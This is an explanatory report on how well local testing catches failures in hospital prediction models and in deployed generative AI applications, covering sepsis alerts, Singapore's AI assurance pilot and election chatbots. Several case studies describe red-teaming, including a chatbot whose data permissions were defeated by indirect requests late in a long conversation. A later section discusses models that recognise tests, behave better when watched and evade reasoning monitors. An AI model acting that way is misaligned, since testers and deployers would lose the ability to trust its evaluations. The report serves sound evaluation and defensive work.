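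Small hospitals also have too few patients to test or tune a model quickly. The two critical access hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 sepsis cases between them in 24 weeks. To measure a sensitivity of around 60% to within 10 percentage points, a hospital needs about 92 cases, which would take each of them roughly ten months to collect. For tuning, Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters, or about three years of patients at one of these hospitals. Small hospitals could pool data with similar hospitals nearby, but would still have to check that the result suits each hospital.

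The survey probably overstates how common local checking is. Its question was whether hospitals had evaluated models with data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital could answer yes if only a larger hospital in its group had run the test. Version 1's results varied widely within one network, so such a test could miss a local failure. The survey also had no question about what a check involved or found, so a hospital that calculated an AUROC once, years ago, could give the same answer as one that sets its threshold from new data every year.

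Only 51% of hospitals responded. The researchers weighted the answers to allow for differences in size, ownership and location, but hospitals interested in technology may still have been more likely to respond. One person answered for each hospital. When asked about accuracy checks, 15% chose "don't know", and only about 3% said that they had checked none of their models.

Newer figures cover the use of AI but not its evaluation. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 69% of hospitals had predictive AI in 2025, a figure that now includes models outside the electronic record.

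### From finding failures to preventing harm

Local checks clearly find problems that a vendor's figures do not show, such as a model that ranks patients almost at random, a threshold that misses most cases, or a laboratory that returns results too slowly for the model. It is much less certain that finding these problems makes patients safer. It does so only if the hospital acts on the findings, staff respond to the better alerts, and their response helps patients.

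Hospitals don't always act on evidence that a model performs poorly. Researchers had been publishing poor results for version 1 since 2021, and version 2 came out in 2022. Yet Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025 more than 100 organisations still used version 1, compared with 95 on version 2. Some of those still using version 1 may have tested it and found that it worked well enough for their patients, but there is no public record of how many did.

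Better alerts don't always change treatment either. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026), a review of nursing-related studies, describes a trial by Scott and colleagues in which sites switched on a septic-shock alert in random order. In one group, 39.0% of patients received early treatment, compared with 38.9% in the other, and the alert had no material effect on shock or the time to antibiotics.

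Other trials found that alerts sped up treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of alerts in emergency departments. Only three examined what happened to patients rather than accuracy alone. One of those three was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival with the alert, compared with about 60% without it.

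The evidence on deaths is weaker because it comes from studies without randomisation. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests better outcomes with Epic's sepsis model. That study found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced an alert based on version 1. However, the researchers identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who look harder for sepsis also record milder cases. If an alert adds 50 mild cases who all survive to 100 cases of whom 20 die, the death rate falls from 20% to 13% without preventing any deaths.

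*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reviews two studies of other sepsis models. In one, patients were 18.7% less likely to die when staff confirmed their alert within three hours than when staff confirmed it later or not at all. But staff may respond faster when a patient is more obviously ill or the ward has more nurses, and both affect survival. The other study compared deaths before and after a model's launch and found 17% fewer than expected, after allowing for patient mix, season and existing trends. This is better evidence, though another change at the same time could still explain part of the fall.

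Evidence about Epic's deterioration model, which performed about as well as the vendor had reported, is also encouraging. At one threshold, the model's alert prompted a nurse and a doctor to discuss the patient together. The nursing review reports that Gallo and colleagues compared patients just above the threshold with those just below it, and found that the alert lowered by 10.4 percentage points the share of patients whose care had to be escalated. The result applies only to patients near that threshold.

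All of these studies test whether an alert helps patients. None compares hospitals that checked their model with hospitals that did not, so they can't show that checking reduces harm. At most, they can show that a good alert sometimes improves care, which gives a hospital a reason to check whether its own alert is good.

A large hospital group adopting version 2 could test this directly by starting every hospital on Epic's suggested threshold of 25, then moving them in random order to thresholds chosen from local data. But an effect on deaths would be hard to detect. Of the 7,401 sepsis patients at the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, about 10% died in hospital. To detect a fall from 10% to 9% with 80% power, a trial would need about 13,500 sepsis patients in each group, before allowing for similarities between patients at the same hospital.

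Time to treatment is easier to measure. About 560 sepsis patients in each group would give 80% power to detect a rise in prompt antibiotics from 60% to 68%, the difference in the Thai trial, though similarities between patients at the same hospital would again raise that number. The group should also count how many patients received antibiotics without having an infection, because a lower threshold could speed up sepsis treatment while exposing many other patients to drugs they did not need.

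## Whether checks catch local failures in generative AI applications

Results are harder to compare across sites for generative AI than for hospital prediction models, because each organisation combines a language model with its own documents, prompts and tools. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot is probably the largest public set of local tests. It began in February 2025 and paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms.

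The AI Verify Foundation, which ran the pilot with its parent IMDA, accepted only applications that were live or intended to go live. An outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the model inside it. The 17 applications came from ten industries, and 12 were for internal use. Testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmark questions, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content. Most built test cases for the particular use.

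### Right recommendations from wrong facts

Changi General Hospital in Singapore uses a language model to summarise reports on colonoscopies and on the tissue that doctors remove during them. The model also uses American guidelines to recommend when the patient should return. The hospital wanted to use these summaries on a large scale without a person checking each one.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how the testing firm SoftServe ran the application on about 100 past reports. SoftServe compared eight facts in each summary, such as the number and size of polyps, with answers from medical experts. It checked the recommendation separately and found that it was sometimes right even when the facts were wrong.

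A model can misread a finding and still give the right advice, because different findings may lead to the same recommendation. Under the guidelines, a patient with five adenomas (polyps that can become cancerous) should return in three years, and so should a patient with a single 12 mm adenoma. If a patient has five adenomas, one of them 12 mm across, and the model reads 12 mm as 2 mm, its advice is still correct. If it makes the same mistake with a patient who has only the 12 mm adenoma, it will recommend a return in seven to ten years. A tester who scored only the recommendations would pass the first case and have no warning of the second.

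The test itself had faults. SoftServe encoded the guidelines in software to check the recommendations, but left out some unusual cases. The testers also skipped a planned check of whether the experts' answers were consistent with one another. The results are confidential, but 100 reports would have been too few to justify removing the human check. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 100 reports would still be compatible with an error rate of 3%. The AI Verify Foundation lists possible improvements, such as showing the source passage for each fact the model extracts, but does not report a retest.

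### A repair that caused a new fault

City Developments, a Singapore property group, had its chatbot retested. Managers use it to ask about sales, leases, hotels and finance, and each may see only some of this information. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights*, the testing firm Knovel Engineering tested about 1,000 interactions, using seven accounts with different permissions across four areas of the business.

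The chatbot usually blocked direct attempts to get restricted data. It also refused indirect requests at the start of a conversation, for example when a user cleared only for property data asked indirectly about a hotel's revenue. The same request worked after the testers had asked several legitimate questions. The combination of a long conversation and indirect wording defeated the safeguard, though neither was enough alone. A test with one question per conversation would have missed the fault.

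Knovel also found that the chatbot gave inconsistent figures when testers reworded a question. The published example is weak, because the two answers for the average time left on a property's leases were 0.02 and 0.0177 years, and 0.0177 rounds to 0.02. The chatbot sometimes answered "unknown" when the database contained the figure, which is more worrying.

After City Developments repaired the chatbot, Knovel ran its tests again. The restricted data stayed hidden and the figures were consistent, but the chatbot had stopped explaining how it reached its answers. It used to list the databases it had searched, but now it refused because it treated the question as out of scope. Testers who repeated only the failed cases would have missed this change.

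This is good evidence that a local check can find a local failure, since no general benchmark includes one company's accounts and permissions. It is weaker evidence that the repair worked, because Knovel did not publish how many attempts succeeded before or after the repair, and a safeguard that stops the original attacks may still fail against new wording. The work took Knovel about 240 hours and City Developments about 50, time that a large company can spare more easily than the online shop could.

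Changi Airport planned a similar sequence for its public chatbot, with a baseline test, improvements and a follow-up. The AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) reports that the testing firm PRISM Eval sent about 27,000 hostile prompts to a copy of the live system, but gives no follow-up figures. PRISM Eval upgraded its platform halfway through, and the old test scripts stopped working. The testers had to rewrite them to finish the remaining categories, so anyone who repeats the test will need to know which version of the platform produced each result. The airport had no accepted standard for how robust a public chatbot should be, and interpreted the results against its own expectations.

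### When poor comprehension looks like safety

Employees of KASIKORN Business Technology Group, part of a large Thai banking group, use an assistant called Jingjai to ask about their insurance and financial benefits. They write in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai spelled with the Roman alphabet. The testing firm Vulcan tried 29 attack techniques on 11 kinds of threat in each of these four formats, for a total of 1,276 cases. The AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* reports the results.

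Attacks in romanised Thai succeeded less often than those in the other formats, but Vulcan found that the assistant had not fully understood them. Vulcan had first checked that the assistant could handle all four formats, but that check was evidently too easy. A better check would use harmless questions in each format that are about as difficult as the attacks. If the assistant fails to answer those, a low rate of successful attacks shows little about its safeguards.

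Attacks in Thai succeeded slightly more often than attacks in English, but each format had only 319 cases. If 10% of the English attacks succeeded, chance could explain a Thai rate of up to about 15% in separate samples. The assistant handled topics widely known to be sensitive in Thailand well, such as insults to the monarchy. It did worse on subtler local matters and showed bias against people from rural areas compared with people from Bangkok.

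In one Thai conversation, the assistant named particular shares when the tester asked for the best ones to buy. This was a failure because the assistant is supposed to give facts without recommendations and because investment advice is regulated, though a general safety test might count the answer as harmless. Vulcan needed no data from the company for its attacks, so the test provides little evidence of whether the assistant answers ordinary insurance questions correctly. The case study recommends stronger controls but does not report a repair or a retest.

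### What the sandbox publishes

Singapore turned the pilot into a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. Each test lasts up to three months and leads to a published case study, according to OECD.AI's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). By May 2026 the scheme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total appears to include the pilot, since the foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 case studies from 2025 and 13 from 2026. The 2026 case studies include a legal research tool, a chatbot for children and a voice system that medical students use to practise talking to patients.

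Under the rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), test results stay confidential to the deployer and the tester, who publish only limited details, so readers learn more about the methods than the results. Participants can exclude regulators, and nobody certifies the application. More companies probably take part because of these rules, but the rules also allow a company to keep a bad result private.

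The testing firm Asenion tested Savos, software that scores CVs and interviews job applicants. In the AI Verify Foundation's case study, *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally*, Asenion explains that it stopped testing each risk as soon as one attack succeeded. If none did, it continued until it had 95% confidence that the failure rate was at most 1%, which takes 299 attacks without a success. The case study does not report how many attacks Asenion tried or which risk tests Savos passed. It also gives no results from the bias audits, which used invented CVs.

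Stopping a test at the first successful attack saves time when any failure is unacceptable, but it makes reruns less informative. If the fifth attack succeeds, the application might fail on 2% of attempts or on 40%. After a repair, the developer can't tell how much the application has improved unless it now resists every attack.

Other results are even vaguer. The AI Verify Foundation's *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting* reports that an accounting system's main workflows "performed reliably" on about 100 documents. It gives no error rate, though an accountant needs to know whether the system made one mistake or ten.

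The sandbox also does little to encourage repeat tests. An application qualifies only if it adds to what the organisers already know, for example by coming from a new industry, so a company that wanted to repeat last year's test on this year's version might not be admitted. Changi General Hospital returned in 2026, but with a different application, a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about clinical guidelines.

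### General benchmarks and tests of use

Several testing firms concluded that general test sets are a poor guide to particular workplaces. The AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025) reports this from a test of a health assistant. *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025), also from the foundation, adds that which answers were acceptable from a Malaysian customer-service chatbot depended on the country's culture and law. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research*, about a test of a legal research tool, explains that a newer judgment can supersede an older one and that a small change in a question can change the correct answer. All these firms sell tailored tests, so they benefit from the conclusion, but their reasons are sound.

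Testing several applications with both a general benchmark and a local test would provide better evidence. If both tests ranked the applications in the same order, a buyer could save money by using the benchmark to make a shortlist. Such comparisons are scarce, and the closest recent work includes a 2026 study by Eyre and colleagues of a chatbot that advises on antibiotics. EMJ's *AI Antibiotic Chatbot Shows Clinical Promise* reports that access to local guidelines improved the advice, but the researchers wanted further refinement before anyone used it on patients. Performance depended partly on whether the chatbot found the right section of the guidelines, which a benchmark of medical knowledge would not measure.

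The pilot of NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) tested applications at three levels: model testing to check what an application can do, red teaming in which people try to make it misbehave, and field testing in which people use it as they normally would. The tasks were to discuss television series without giving away the plot, plan meals for people with different needs, and help with travel. Since all the applications in a group had the same task, evaluators could compare them, which the Singapore case studies do not allow. They could also see whether an application that passed the model tests caused trouble in ordinary use. But people who try out a meal planner for a study may not behave like staff who depend on a tool at work, so ARIA is better evidence for the three-level method than for how often workplace applications fail.

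### Voting questions and the interface tested

A test with the right questions may still be run on the wrong system configuration. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good covered seven chatbots' answers to questions about voting logistics. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for OpenAI's ChatGPT.

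Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. Other companies' software sends requests to the model through this interface, which can lack instructions and safeguards that Anthropic adds to its own website. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the website.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible but describes only what may have happened. The nonprofit's reply addresses it directly, but the strength of that reply depends on how many questions the nonprofit asked on the website. If the true error rates were 33% through the developer interface and 23% on the website, separate samples would need about 310 questions each to have an 80% chance of revealing the difference. With a few dozen questions, the two rates could easily look comparable. Asking the same questions through both interfaces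 on the same day, and reporting the results separately, would show whether the rates differ with fewer questions.

A voter who uses Claude's website needs the error rate measured there, while a county that builds an election helpline on the developer interface needs the interface's error rate and has to add and test its own safeguards. Anyone with the original questions and scoring rules could check Microsoft's claim that it had improved Copilot's election answers.

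### Models that recognise a test

Tests of an application before launch usually assume that the model will behave the same way afterwards, but that assumption is becoming less safe. In November 2026, OpenAI published a system card, which reports a model's tests and risks, for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

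A model can pick up many clues that a test case is artificial. The customers may have names like "John Doe", the order database may contain only six orders, or a document may offer an unusually convenient chance to break a rule. Testers can sometimes tell from a model's written reasoning that it has recognised a test, but a model could recognise one without any sign of it in that reasoning.

Recognition is harmless if the model behaves the same way regardless. To see the damage if it does not, suppose the online shop tests whether its refund assistant follows the rule against promising refunds that a clerk has not approved. In this invented example, the model always follows the rule when it recognises a test and breaks it 5% of the time otherwise:

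| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases the model recognises | 60% | 90% |
| Rule broken in the test | 2% | 0.5% |
| Rule broken in real use | 5% | 5% |

The old version meets a limit of 3% in tests, but it breaks the rule more often than that with real customers. The new version appears to be four times better, but the only change is that it is better at detecting tests. More test cases would not help, because they would only measure more precisely how often each version breaks the rule in tests, rather than with customers.

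OpenAI's results are open to a similar doubt. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. The improvement may be real, even if the models showed signs of recognizing the simulation. But a company that plans to use the models cannot tell from these tasks alone how much of the improvement will carry over to its own office.

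If a model can recognise a test, this mainly affects checks on its conduct, such as whether it follows rules, reports its mistakes or stays within its permissions. It matters less for checks on ability. If the hospital's discharge tool cannot read a scanned letter, it will fail whether or not it recognises the test.

A deployer can check whether a model behaves differently when a case looks like a test by running each case in two forms, one obviously artificial and one built from real records with the identifying details changed. If the model breaks more rules in the realistic form, the deployer should disregard the artificial results. A silent trial is better because the inputs are real, although a model that acts through tools may detect that its actions have no effect. After launch, staff can compare the rate of broken rules in a sample of real conversations with the rate in the test.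 Limits outside the model, such as the server check on refunds, work whether or not the model behaves differently in tests.

### Counting the failures that tests miss

The Singapore cases show that outside testers can find faults specific to one organisation, but not how common such faults are. The companies volunteered, and those that invite an outside tester are probably more careful than most. The companies also help decide what the public learns, and the testing firms want to attract customers. Some of these firms may soon have to meet a common standard, because Singapore announced an accreditation programme for AI testers in May 2026.

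A list of the faults that testers found also does not show how many they missed. A hospital using a sepsis model can count the patients who developed sepsis without an alert. Nobody keeps a similar count of the restricted figures a chatbot has revealed, because the person who receives one may not know it was restricted.

Two firms testing independently could provide an estimate of how many faults remain unfound. Suppose one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second firm found half of the first firm's faults. If its 15 faults are also half of all the faults, there are 30 in total. Together the firms found 25, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because both firms are likely to find the obvious faults and miss the obscure ones. Changi Airport hired two firms, but they looked for mostly different problems, so their results could not have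 supported this calculation.

A cheaper method is to plant faults. City Developments could give one test account access it should not have, or change a few figures in a copy of the database, and see whether the testers notice. If they find 8 of 10 planted faults, they have probably missed some real ones. The company could then review a random sample of conversations each month for six months and record every fault that the tests should have caught. With such results from 30 applications, Singapore could report, without naming the companies, how often testing misses a failure.
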